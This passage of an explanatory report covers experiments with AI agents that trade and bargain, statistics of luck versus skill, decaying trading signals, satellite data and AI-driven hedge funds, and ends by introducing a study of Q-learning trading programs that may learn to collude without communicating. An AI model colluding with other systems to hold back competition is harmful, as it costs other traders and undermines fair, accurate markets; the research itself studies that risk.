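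## Experiments with AI agents that trade and bargain

The calculations so far assume that a far more capable AI would forecast prices better than the people it trades with. Such an AI can't be tested yet, but startups and researchers have let existing models trade as *AI agents*, programs that use a language model to choose actions and carry them out without asking a person. Most of these agents have lost money in real markets, but when agents trade or bargain with one another, the more capable ones usually do better.

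### Live trading contests

The startup Nof1 runs the best-known contest, Alpha Arena. In its first season, in autumn 2025, six language models each received $10,000 and traded cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks. Every three minutes, a program sent each model the latest prices and its current holdings, and the model chose whether to buy, sell or hold. Only DeepSeek and Qwen made a profit. ChatGPT lost 63% of its money, and Gemini, Grok and Claude also made losses, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*.

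Nof1 then held four contests in which eight models traded American technology shares. The contests ran from 20 November to 3 December 2025, according to *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a student project that analyses the results. Each model received $10,000 per contest. One contest required defensive trading, another let the models see how their rivals were doing, and a third involved a lot of borrowed money. Together the models lost about a third of their capital, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, according to Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*.

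The models did worse than a trader who picked shares at random and paid no costs, who would make a profit roughly half the time. Trading costs are one likely reason. In the contest where models could see their rivals' results, xAI's Grok 4.20 traded 158 times and Alibaba's Qwen traded 1,418 times. If each trade cost $1, Qwen would have spent 14% of its starting money on costs in two weeks, and Grok less than 2%.

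Jay Azhang, Nof1's founder, told Bloomberg that the models also trade at the wrong times and bet the wrong amounts. He thinks they can't correctly weigh the many factors that move a share price.

Grok 4.20 was the only model to make money overall, turning $10,000 into about $11,060, according to a post on X cited in Finviz's *Elon Musk's Grok 4.20 Beats OpenAI, Google Models In Live Stock Trading*. It took part anonymously as a "mystery model", apparently because xAI hadn't released it yet.

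HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) reports on a longer contest with newer models. Starting in April 2026, ten models with $100,000 each traded for six weeks on live prices, mostly of currencies. Qwen gained 9.9% and DeepSeek lost 15.1%, though another passage in the same source gives the strongest return to Moonshot AI's Kimi. GPT-5.4 roughly broke even, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost money and made more than 1,000 trades. The models' trading ranking didn't match their ranking on the school's own reasoning tests.

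Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, tracked 11 such contests. At least one model made money in each of them, but the median model made money in only two. When several models compete, at least one is likely to make money even if each has a low chance of doing so. For example, if eight models each have an independent one-in-five chance of a profit, at least one makes a profit 83% of the time.

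### Luck and skill over two weeks

Suppose a trader expects to beat the market by $\mu$ a year, while luck typically moves its result by $\sigma$ a year in either direction. Over $T$ years, the expected gain grows to $\mu T$, but the effect of luck grows only to $\sigma\sqrt{T}$, because good and bad days partly cancel out. The ratio of skill to luck is therefore

$$\frac{\mu T}{\sigma\sqrt{T}} = \frac{\mu}{\sigma}\sqrt{T}.$$

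Suppose a trader expects to beat the market by 20% a year, which would be an outstanding record, and its results typically vary by 2% a day, or about 32% a year. In a two-week contest, its expected gain over the market is 0.8%, while luck typically adds or subtracts 6.3%. The trader would beat the market in about 55% of such contests, hardly more often than a trader with no skill. Its expected gain would take about ten years to reach twice the typical effect of luck. Borrowing doesn't shorten this time, because it multiplies the expected gain and the effect of luck equally.

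*Zero alpha* (2025), a blog post about Alpha Arena's first season, compares the models with a simulated trader that bought and sold at random. Partway through the season, DeepSeek and Qwen had both more than doubled their money. In about 10% of simulations, the random trader did as well as the best model. If six such traders had entered independently, the chance that at least one did that well would have been 47%. Prices soon turned, and DeepSeek and Qwen lost most of their gains.

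The results from Hong Kong could also be mostly luck. If ten unskilled traders' results typically vary by 8% over six weeks, we should expect the best to finish about 25 percentage points ahead of the worst. The actual gap was 25 points, and 8% is not unusual for someone trading currencies with borrowed money.

But even a short contest can rule out enormous skill. An AI that doubled its money every month, as in the earlier compounding example, would gain about 41% in a typical fortnight, far more than luck usually adds or subtracts. Grok 4.20 gained about 11% over its four contests, and every other model lost money. We can't tell whether any of these models had a modest edge, but they very probably couldn't have kept doubling their money every month.

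We can't infer from the contests how a sole holder would do, because most of the models were public, and people who favour wide access would expect a public model to earn little. Grok 4.20 is a partial exception if other traders couldn't use it yet, but its good results over one fortnight are weak evidence.

The agents also lacked much of what a professional trader has, such as private research and efficient ways to place orders. Moran expects that the same agents would do better inside a top hedge fund.

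A fund with a successful agent would also have no reason to enter it in a public contest, so the public results are biased towards agents that don't work. In *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue Management, wrote that he had found no AI trading bot with a lasting edge, but he expected that anyone who built one would earn more by trading in secret than by attracting attention. Ethan Mollick's argument about the first superhuman AI rests on the same incentive.

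### Why past prices are a poor test

A *backtest* simulates how a strategy would have done on past prices, so it can provide more than two weeks of evidence. Backtests work badly for language models, though, because the models' training data includes accounts of what happened next.

Suppose a researcher gives a 2026 model a February 2020 news report about a new virus and asks whether to buy airline shares, which collapsed soon afterward. The model's training data contains thousands of later articles about grounded planes and empty airports, so the researcher could mistake its correct advice not to buy for forecasting skill. Traders call this problem *lookahead bias*. Telling the model to ignore what it knows is not a reliable solution, since nobody can check how much that knowledge influenced the answer.

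The Stanford researchers avoided this problem by training their model only on older data. This is much harder with a language model, which learns from an enormous amount of text, most of it recent. Researchers can reliably test it only on events after its training ended, which may leave just a few months before a new model replaces it. Even the outstanding trader in the example above would beat the market over six months only about two thirds of the time. Researchers therefore have to choose between long tests on events the model may have seen in training and tests on later events that are too short to be reliable.

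AI also makes it easier to produce misleading backtests based on the false patterns that CFA Institute warned about. If an agent tests 1,000 worthless strategies, and each has a one-in-twenty chance of passing by luck, about 50 will look profitable. In *Brave New Backtest*, Longmore (2026) asks who pays the trader in any given strategy, and why. If nobody has a good reason to keep losing money to the trader, the profit probably isn't real.

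### Better assistants than traders

Models do better when they handle part of a trader's job and a person checks the result. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity for stock market predictions, using a simple question, a more structured request, and instructions to reason step by step. The models repeatedly misunderstood financial ideas, carried mistakes from one step to the next, and relied on outdated or invented facts, but with proper guidance and supervision they could outperform the market.

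Predicting a company's earnings is a narrower task than managing a portfolio. The investment firm Intelligent Alpha gives ten models company filings, analysts' forecasts, transcripts, economic data and up to ten web searches. ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025, the best result up to then. Doug Clinton, who runs the firm, says the models tend to improve with every release, but he also runs a fund based on language models, so he has an interest in their success. Even a correct prediction may not make a trader money, because the price may already reflect it.

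Mathematical work provides similar evidence. In *New LLMs are proving to be surprisingly good quants*, Mannix (2026) describes how Mark Higgins, a former co-head of quantitative research at JP Morgan, set out in January to solve an options-pricing problem that had bothered him for much of his career. Mannix concludes that models have become good enough at mathematics to plausibly help with such research. In *Where AI trading models work (and where they still fall short)*, the market maker Optiver reports that a trader gave models the firm's exam for interns. The latest models could price simple scenarios, reason through rules and outline basic strategies.

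A sole holder would therefore not need an AI that could trade alone, because the holder could use the AI to find pricing errors and rely on people and ordinary trading programs to decide how much to buy and when. This would weaken the argument that the holder could trade with very few staff, and more people could reveal the secret.

### Three agents who each know part of the answer

An agent's results in real-market contests depend on its skill, but also on luck and everything else that moves prices. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, removed most of these other influences by building small markets in which he knew the right price in advance but the agents did not.

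Three agents bet on whether a company will make a large profit. A "Yes" share pays £1 if it does and nothing if it doesn't. The answer depends on whether sales are good in each of three countries, say France, Spain and Italy, each of which has an even chance of good sales. No agent knows about all three countries, but together they know enough to work out the answer. They take turns trading, and each trades once, twice or three times.

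The agents trade with a formula that always sets a price, which replaces a human market maker. If the answer is Yes, an agent that moves the price of a Yes share from $p$ to $p'$ earns

$$£100 \times \ln\frac{p'}{p}.$$

If the answer is No, the same formula applies to the price of a "No" share, which is always £1 minus the price of a Yes share. Under this rule, an agent that cares only about its current trade does best by moving the Yes price to match the probability it assigns to Yes. For example, an agent that thinks Yes has a 75% chance should move the Yes price to 75p.

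In the easiest version, the company makes its profit if sales are good in at least two countries, and they are in fact good in all three. Agent A knows only that sales are good in France. Since there is a 75% chance of good sales in Spain or Italy, it moves the price from 50p to 75p and earns £41. Agent B knows only that sales are good in Spain. It can infer that they are also good in France, because otherwise A would have moved the price to 25p. Good sales in two countries are enough, so B pushes the price to nearly £1 and earns £29.

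The medium and hard versions require good sales in all three countries. In the medium version, sales in Italy are bad, so agent C, which has the information about Italy, can work out the answer without help. In the hard version, sales are good in all three countries, and C has to infer this from the prices A and B set.

In the hardest version, the company makes its profit if sales are good in exactly two of three countries, and each agent knows about two of the three. Sales are good in all three, so the right price is zero. A knows that sales are good in Spain and Italy. Whether the company makes its profit then depends on France, so A sets the price at 50p. B knows that sales are good in France and Italy and also leaves the price at 50p. C knows that sales are good in France and Spain and has to work out whether they are good in Italy.

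C can do this by imagining that sales in Italy are bad. B would then know that France was good and Italy bad, and would need to work out whether Spain was good. If Spain had also been bad, A would have seen two bad countries and set the price at zero. A set it at 50p, so B would have realised that Spain was good, making exactly two good countries, and pushed the price to £1. B didn't do that, so Italy must be good as well, and C should push the price to zero.

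A theorem by the economist Michael Ostrovsky implies that rational agents would find the right price in all four versions. Galanis tested this in January 2026 with eight smaller or older models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Grouped into twelve teams of three, the models traded in 1,772 markets. In the easy and medium versions, the typical market ended almost exactly at the right price. In the hard version, the typical market gave the right answer a probability of about 73%, and in the hardest version 50%, which is no better than chance.

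In April he ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were then among the most capable models. The table shows how often the final price was within 10p of the right one.

| Teams | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four most capable teams in January | 66% | 87% | 44% | 22% |
| Four teams in April | 81% | 100% | 51% | 17% |

The newer models did better in every version except the hardest, where the difference was small and could easily be chance. Their mistakes in that version were of a less costly kind, though. In January, 30% of its markets ended within 10p of the wrong answer and 38% ended near 50p. In April, 10% ended within 10p of the wrong answer and 66% ended near 50p. An agent that leaves the price at 50p loses no money, but that price gives no indication of which answer is right.

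The hardest version is based on a well-known logic puzzle about people who have to work out the colour of their own hats. The January models could describe the puzzle when Galanis asked about it separately, but none appeared to recognise it in the market. People also struggle with this kind of reasoning. In similar experiments, most manage no more than two steps.

This weakens the argument that wide access makes prices accurate, at least when each fund has its own private data. In that case, prices become accurate only if the funds' AIs can infer what other traders know, and equally capable agents usually failed to do this in Galanis's hardest markets.

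### What an agent gains from being more capable

Galanis also measured how an agent's profit depends on its capability. His measure of capability was the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from tests of reasoning, mathematics, programming and other skills. The January models scored between 7 and 46. An agent earned £14.08 more for each additional point of its own score, and £11.02 less for each additional point of its team's average.

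An agent's own score is part of its team's average, so a ten-point improvement in one agent raises the average by 3.3 points. If its two rivals stay the same, the agent earns about

$$10 \times £14.08 - 3.3 \times £11.02 \approx £104$$

more. If both rivals also improve by ten points, the average rises by ten points too, and each agent earns only about £31 more. The first agent therefore loses about 70% of its gain when the others catch up. By coincidence, this is close to Kyle's single-round model, in which each of three equally informed traders earns 29% of what one would earn alone.

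In a market that starts at 50p, the formula pays the three agents at most £69 in total, however much money they have, so an extra £104 for a stronger agent must come largely from the others' mistakes. The agents lost £46 each on average, whereas perfectly rational ones would have gained £25.

If all three agents improve, they can all earn more, because the formula pays them for making the price more accurate. The stock market has no such subsidy, so wide access there would probably reduce the gain by more than 70%.

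The estimate has two weaknesses. Eight of the twelve teams consisted of three copies of the same model, so only data from the other four can separate the effect of an agent's own capability from that of its team. Together, the factors Galanis considered, including capability, market difficulty and trading order, explained just 6% of the variation in profits.

He also checked whether the January agents planned ahead. In some markets they could post public messages, where they usually revealed less than in their private notes. An agent can safely tell the truth after its last trade, but the agents' openness didn't follow this pattern. They were more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9, when a market might end, even in nine-round markets, where round 6 was no agent's last turn. The agents that traded first and second were not noticeably more open on their own last turns.

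This matters because a sole holder would need to spread its purchases over the day, as Kyle's lone trader does. An AI that couldn't plan nine rounds ahead would struggle to do this by itself, although a person or an ordinary program could split up its orders.

### Bargaining over real goods

A stronger agent may also gain by bargaining better, even if it has no information that the other side lacks. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a test of this among 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent, with a budget of $100, then posted offers, haggled and agreed on deals in the company's chat system without consulting anybody.

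Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, represented everyone. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The employees knew that only one of the markets would count, but not which one or how they differed. In the market that counted, which used only Opus, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees actually exchanged the goods.

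In the mixed markets, people with Opus made about two more deals each than people with Haiku. On average, an Opus seller also got $2.68 more for an item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the average price of about $20. In one case, Opus got $65 for a broken folding bike that Haiku sold to the same buyer for $38.

If both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, the two effects almost cancel and the price rises by only 23 cents. As in Galanis's markets, most of the benefit of a better agent disappears when the other side has one too.

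Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers, compared with $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 that an Opus buyer saved on the same item. The gap is probably larger than the effect of the buyer's model, since the two averages cover different items. The smaller estimates could also be somewhat too high because, as Anthropic notes, deals didn't happen at random, and Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities.

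The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's deals and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that could be chance. Telling an agent to negotiate aggressively had no clear effect on prices.

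### When capability is not enough

Both agents in Project Deal came from the same company. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and found that the stronger model doesn't always get the better deal. In each negotiation, a buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity of goods and a payment. Only the buyer knew the demand for the goods.

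More capable models were better at creating value. Ignoring the cost of delay, the best models achieved 98.9% of the largest possible joint profit, compared with 91.0% for the weakest group. The weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the best models never did. But the models took an average of about three rounds to agree, when perfectly rational negotiators would have needed 1.25. In a version where waiting was costly, this delay wasted 21% to 34% of the possible profit.

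Capability was a much less reliable guide to who got the larger share. Among OpenAI's models, a stronger buyer did slightly better. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, GPT-5.2 won 37.9% of the profit and the weaker GPT-5-mini won 35.2%. But Alibaba's best Qwen model, though highly capable, kept only 27% when it sold to other companies' models, less than any of its rivals. Qwen buyers also won an average of 70% against Qwen sellers, so the model seems to concede too much when it sells.

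Instructions had the largest effect on each side's share. Each agent's instructions specified how much both sides would lose by waiting, and these figures explained 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment's design could account for. A firm can therefore improve its share by making its agent more or less patient than the firm itself is. This seems to contradict Project Deal, where aggressive instructions had no clear effect. The results may differ because only an employee's own agent saw the instructions in Project Deal, whereas both sides in Liang and Xu's experiment knew how patient the other was supposed to be.

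The stronger AI's advantage could therefore depend on how its developer had trained it. If the AI was very good at research but too eager to agree, its sole holder might lose some gains when the AI bargained with a weaker opponent.

### From small markets to deep ones

These experiments make it too easy for a strong agent to find someone to trade with. Galanis's formula keeps trading with an agent that keeps winning, whereas a human market maker would become suspicious. The agents in Project Deal had money to spend and were there to make deals, but many people in a real market could refuse to trade.

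On the other hand, the differences in capability were modest, since Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 belong to the same generation of Anthropic's models. A sole holder's AI could be much further ahead of its rivals, but we can't simply extrapolate the results to a larger gap. A better AI would help its holder more if weaker traders kept making mistakes it could exploit, but in Galanis's hardest markets, better models mostly learned to avoid their own mistakes.

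The finding that people didn't notice their losses probably applies least to heavily traded shares. Someone who sells a share for $100 can see a minute later that it costs $101, and trading firms measure such losses on every order. The seller of a used bike never finds out what a better negotiator would have got for it, and the owner of a small company, a patent or a piece of land is in a similar position. A sole holder that could save 12% on private purchases, as Opus buyers did on their colleagues' belongings, would gain $1.2 billion on every $10 billion it spent. But sellers of valuable property usually hire advisers and invite several bids, so the saving would probably be smaller.

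Giving everybody a weak AI agent could also make the sole holder of a far better one richer, because the weak agents may trade too much. Robinhood, an American broker with millions of customers, announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts, as Galanis notes. If those agents trade as often and as badly as most of the models in Alpha Arena, they will add to the noise trading that informed traders profit from.

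## What happened to returns when an information advantage spread

Competition is slower and more uneven in real markets than in a theoretical model, because traders have different budgets, skills and data. Researchers have measured what happened to returns after academics published trading signals, after a company began selling satellite data, and after hedge funds adopted AI. These advantages were all far smaller than the one a sole holder might have, but the studies show how long a smaller advantage lasts and who loses money to it.

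### Signals that anyone could read about

Finance journals have published many signals that seemed to predict share prices. For example, companies that invest heavily have tended to do worse afterwards than companies that don't. Any fund that reads the paper can trade on the signal. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), McLean and Pontiff rebuilt 97 signals from 80 studies. For most signals, they simulated a trader who bought the fifth of shares that looked best and sold short (borrowed and sold) the fifth that looked worst.

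A signal can stop working because other traders have started to use it. It may also never have worked, and only have fitted the original data by chance, which statisticians call *overfitting*. An overfitted signal fails as soon as the researcher's data end, whether or not anyone reads the paper, whereas competition starts only when other traders learn about the signal. On average, 56 months passed between the end of the data and publication. McLean and Pontiff used this gap to separate the two causes, with the equation

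$$R_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta_1 S_{it} + \beta_2 P_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

Here $R_{it}$ is the return on signal $i$ in month $t$, and $\alpha_i$ is that signal's average return in the original data. $S_{it}$ equals 1 in the months between the end of the data and publication, $P_{it}$ equals 1 after publication, and both are otherwise 0. The last term captures random variation. The average signal earned 0.582% a month in the original data. The estimates of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ were −0.150 and −0.337 percentage points.

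| Period | Estimated monthly return | Fall from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.582% | |
| After the data, before publication | 0.432% | 26% |
| After publication | 0.245% | 58% |

By this estimate, overfitting explains a loss of at most 26% of the original return, because some traders probably heard about the signals before publication and may have caused part of that loss. Competition explains a further loss of at least 32% of the original return. After publication, people traded more in the shares that a signal picked out, and short sellers focused more on those with low predicted returns. Returns held up best in shares that are volatile or hard to trade, so part of what remained may have been too costly to collect.

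Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, give a reason to doubt that publication caused the decay in returns. They used a computer to calculate about 29,000 ratios from companies' accounts, without a theory of which would matter, and kept those that predicted returns well in the same years as the published signals. After those years, the published signals kept 53% of their original return and the computer's ratios kept 51%. The computer's ratios had not been recommended in journals, so investors reading journals can't be the main reason for the decay.

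Competition could still be the cause, since a fund can find a signal by computer without reading about it in a journal. Chen and colleagues also looked at the 20 kinds of ratio that had worked best between 1963 and 1980. From 1981 to 2004, these lost none of their return on average. After 2004, they earned only about 40% of what they had earned between 1963 and 1980. Overfitting would have made returns fall from 1981, so something else must have changed around 2004. Chen and colleagues mention the rise of the internet as one possible explanation, because it made data cheaper and trading easier. If that is right, an advantage based entirely on public accounts lasted for more than two decades, then shrank by more than half when the means of finding it spread.

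*Why and how systematic strategies decay*, a paper on the website of the investment firm Capital Fund Management, finds that competition and overfitting both contribute to the decay. It measures how much of a signal's Sharpe ratio, its return relative to its volatility, disappears outside the original data. The loss is five percentage points greater for each later year of publication. That fits growing competition, but it also fits growing overfitting, as researchers test more and more signals until one works. The other important predictors, such as the number of operations needed to calculate the signal, point to overfitting. Capital Fund Management has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells investment strategies, but a finding that strategies decay is unlikely to help sell them.

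The Stanford model that adjusted mutual funds' portfolios also used only public data. LeCompte's *“Hire” an AI Analyst?* describes it as a random forest, a method that combines the predictions of many simple decision trees, with 170 inputs. The technique is modest by today's standards, yet the model did better than 93% of the human managers over their whole careers at the funds. Ed deHaan and his colleagues interpret its gains as a minimum estimate of what it would have cost a manager to get the same insights from public data, because managers would have bought the insights if they had cost less than that. But statisticians developed random forests only around 2001, so no manager could have bought this one in the first decade of the simulation. The decline of the accounting ratios after 2004 supports Suzie Noh's expectation that much of the model's advantage would disappear if everybody used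 it.

### Data that only some traders could buy

Sam Walton, the founder of Walmart, used to fly over car parks and count cars to see how his shops were doing. In 2011 RS Metrics began selling daily car counts from satellite images. A subscription cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and most of the customers were hedge funds.

*On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data* (Katona, Painter and colleagues, 2025) used RS Metrics' car-park data on 44 American retailers and about 67,000 shops from 2011 to 2017. It simulated a trader who bought shares in the 25% of retailers whose car parks had filled up most compared with the previous year, and sold short the 25% whose car parks had emptied most. Over the three days around each company's earnings report, the first group beat the market by 1.66% and the second trailed it by 3.10%. The cost of borrowing shares barely reduced the 4.76%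 gap.

A small fund could have covered the price of the data with such returns. The strategy earned 4.76% four times a year, or about 19%. If a subscription cost $500,000 a year, a fund that bought $2.6 million of shares and sold short another $2.6 million would have broken even, before other costs. That makes it odd that so few investors subscribed. Fund managers who did not subscribe mentioned the price and the difficulty of processing the images and combining them with their other research. The strategy could also absorb only a limited amount of money, because about 23 retailers reported in a typical quarter and it bought only about six and sold short about six.

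To find out who gained, Katona and colleagues compared each retailer the satellites covered with similar competitors they didn't, before and after coverage began. Short sellers became better at anticipating bad news about the covered retailers. Individual investors became worse at anticipating news, mainly because they bought shares in retailers that were about to report bad results. They couldn't copy the short sellers, because the public saw short-selling figures only twice a month, after a delay.

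Everyone else who traded these shares also faced higher costs. In the weeks before earnings reports, the gap between buying and selling prices rose by 19% and price impact by 29%, as models of adverse selection predict. The effect was strongest for small, young and volatile companies.

Prices didn't become more accurate at first. More accurate prices would have moved more before the earnings report and less on the day itself. Katona and colleagues detected no such shift on average, but they did find one starting about three years after a retailer's coverage began, as more investors adopted this kind of data.

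This is hard to reconcile with the model in which two identically informed traders are enough to make prices accurate almost immediately. Several funds had the same counts, yet most of the profit was still available on the day of the report. One likely reason is that short selling was too small a part of all trading to stand out from other people's orders. The funds may also have drawn different conclusions from the images. When Orbital Insight began selling rival counts in 2015, a trader who combined both companies' data could have earned even more, which suggests that neither set was complete.

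The comparison calls for caution because RS Metrics chose which retailers to cover, and the competitors may have had other new data about them, such as credit card records. The method for identifying individuals' trades also missed 65% of the orders that another team placed to test it. Katona and colleagues got similar results with other methods, but they don't claim that the short sellers' profits came entirely from individuals.

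Quartz noted that an opportunity still existed eight years after the data first went on sale. It expected the opportunity to disappear soon, because newcomers were trying to make satellite data cheaper and the research had drawn attention to the opportunity.

### Funds that adopted AI

NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026) summarises a study by Shuang Chen, Clemens Sialm and David Xu that compared hedge funds that described their trading as AI-driven with thousands of other American hedge funds between 2005 and 2024. Before 2017, the AI-driven funds earned about half a percentage point more a month, or roughly 6 percentage points a year. After that, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

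Even the funds that adopted AI first didn't keep their advantage for long, so the decline wasn't just due to weaker imitators lowering the average. The original advantage didn't come only from good management, because AI-driven funds also beat other funds run by the same firm, by about 0.35 points a month. The main doubts are that a modest advantage could be hard to detect, since only 2.7% of the funds counted as AI-driven in 2023, and that funds were classified using their own descriptions, which some may have written to attract clients.

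Language models then gave some funds a new advantage. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) inferred which hedge funds used ChatGPT from quarterly reports of the shares each fund held, because the researchers couldn't observe this directly. They first measured how much of a fund's trading ordinary financial data could explain, then how much more ChatGPT's analysis of transcripts of companies' calls with investors could explain. The larger the increase, the more the fund seemed to rely on AI. By this measure, 21% of hedge funds used it in 2022, more than 40% in 2023 and almost 60% in 2024.

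After ChatGPT's release, a fund at the upper quartile of reliance on AI earned 2% to 4% more a year, adjusted for risk, than one at the lower quartile. Trades that agreed with ChatGPT's analysis earned 2.57% in a quarter, compared with 0.35% for trades that disagreed. For a $10 billion fund, an extra 2% to 4% would be $200 million to $400 million a year, far less than the growth required for the compounding argument to hold.

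Goyal (2025), in a conference discussion of the paper, calls measuring funds' reliance on ChatGPT the biggest challenge, though he finds the solution reasonable. A fund whose analysts drew the same conclusions from the same calls would look like a ChatGPT user. The figure of 21% for 2022 seems high, given that ChatGPT came out that November, although programmers could use the underlying model from March. But Sheng and colleagues surveyed fund managers, and those who reported using AI tended to score higher on the measure. If the measure only captured good analysts, it should have predicted returns equally well before ChatGPT existed, and it didn't.

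The study of AI-driven funds found no advantage in the same years, but those funds traded differently from the funds that used ChatGPT. Most AI-driven funds followed economic trends across many markets and traded instruments that are easy to buy and sell, which is also where published signals lost most of their value. The ChatGPT users gained mainly from information about individual companies. ChatGPT may therefore have let funds profit from a new set of pricing errors as the ones an older tool could exploit were running out.

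The newer advantage already seems to be shrinking too. *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023) had ChatGPT judge whether news was good or bad for a company's shares. Later versions of the study found that the returns from trading on these judgements fell as language models spread. A decline over a few years could be partly luck, but it matches what happened to the earlier AI funds. The models that funds used up to 2024 were also far weaker than those anyone can rent today.

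ChatGPT outages provide another kind of evidence, because traders don't choose when they happen. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that people traded fewer shares during outages, especially in companies that had just published news. Singapore Management University, where the research took place, put the fall at about 10% of normal volume. The researchers checked that no other major service had failed at the same time. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) looked only at individual investors and found a fall of 5.6%.

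Orders also moved prices less while ChatGPT was down. In Kyle's model, orders have less effect on prices when fewer of them come from informed traders. So at least some users seem to have been trading on knowledge that others lacked, even though anyone could ask ChatGPT the same question. Cheng and colleagues found that trading with ChatGPT's help made prices more informative in the long run. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* similarly finds signs that prices absorb information more slowly during outages.

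An outage is a limited test of wide access, since a trader who loses ChatGPT for an hour may wait for it to return. The volume figures also don't measure whether its users made money. But Sheng and colleagues found the same sequence as in the satellite study. Hedge funds' use of AI made prices more accurate and initially widened the gap between informed and uninformed traders.

### Why the same model pays some traders more

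Although everyone could use ChatGPT, Sheng and colleagues found no significant benefit for mutual funds and other investors that weren't hedge funds. Among hedge funds, only the large, old and active ones gained. Funds that had hired AI specialists before ChatGPT came out gained much more than the rest.

A fund's size matters partly because many of the costs are fixed. Suppose that a fund needs three specialists and a data subscription to use a language model well, at $2 million a year, and that this raises its annual return by three percentage points. A fund with $5 billion gains $150 million, far more than the cost, while a fund with $50 million using the same model gains only $1.5 million, which is $500,000 less than the cost.

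A large fund can also do more with a good forecast. The satellite strategy earned most of its profit from bad news, so a trader had to be able to borrow shares and absorb losses if their prices rose before they fell. The surviving returns on published signals were in shares that are expensive to trade, where a fund can keep more of its profit by placing orders carefully. Computing power can be another barrier because a firm with more of it can use the same model to examine more companies, and XTX's and Jane Street's spending on data centres suggests that this matters.

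Private data may matter most. A fund that combined satellite car counts from two sellers had data that a fund with only one set lacked, and a better model would not have supplied the missing counts. Sole access to a model is therefore only one kind of advantage, and wide access to it leaves the others in place. They might become more valuable if the skill needed to analyse data becomes widely available while the data remain scarce.

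The evidence on whether funds with similar AI make the same trades has changed between drafts of one paper. The August 2025 draft of Chen, Sialm and Xu's *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* reported that AI-driven funds' returns moved together more than those of other funds. The 2026 version finds the reverse, with an average correlation of 0.021 between two AI-driven funds and 0.124 between other funds with the same type of strategy. (A correlation of 1 means that two funds always rise and fall together, and 0 means that their returns are unrelated.) If the later figure is right, the AI-driven funds' advantage faded even though they were not all competing for the same mispriced shares. Some of the competition may have come from trading firms outside the sample.

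The models themselves now spread quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. With a lag that short, a trader who had sole access to the best model would have little time to profit before others could run a comparable one.

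But that figure compares only models that developers have released. A developer that used a new model privately for six months before releasing it would be ten months ahead of people with open-weight models, and the estimate would still be four months. The estimate also relies on general tests of ability, and in the Hong Kong trading contest the models' results didn't match their ranking on reasoning tests. A model could be four months behind on mathematics and much further behind, or not behind at all, at predicting a retailer's sales.

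A fund that downloads an equally good model still needs data, people and money before it can compete away others' profits. Satellite counts were on sale to any fund that could pay, but it took about three years for their availability to visibly affect prices.

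## How markets behave when many traders use similar AI

Even if hundreds of funds have the same AI, and the data and people to use it, prices become accurate only if the funds compete. Economists assume they will, using models in which each trader can gain by breaking any agreement not to compete. But programs that learn from experience may not come to compete in this way. Traders who rely on similar AI may also all make the same mistake, which competition between them can't correct.

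### Programs that learn to hold back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, built a repeated version of Kyle's market to test whether trading programs would learn to compete. Each period has a new asset that expires at the end of the period, like an option on its last day. Two programs are given the asset's exact payoff. The market also includes the usual noise traders and market maker, plus investors who ignore news and buy when the price is below the asset's usual value and sell when it is above. When an asset is worth more than usual, these investors sell it too cheaply, and the programs can profit by buying it.

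The programs use *Q-learning*, a simple kind of reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with an estimate, $Q$, for every order it could place in every situation. A situation consists of the asset's value today and the previous asset's value and price. After each trade, the program updates its estimate for the order it has just placed:

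$$Q_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(\pi + \rho\,Q_{\text{next}}).$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit from the trade, and $Q_{\text{next}}$ is the highest estimate in the table for the situation that follows. The number $\rho$, usually 0.95, sets how much future profits count, and $\alpha$, usually 0.01, sets how much weight the newest result gets. The programs start by placing random orders and gradually shift to the orders with the highest estimates. They can't send each other messages, and nobody tells them that they have a rival.

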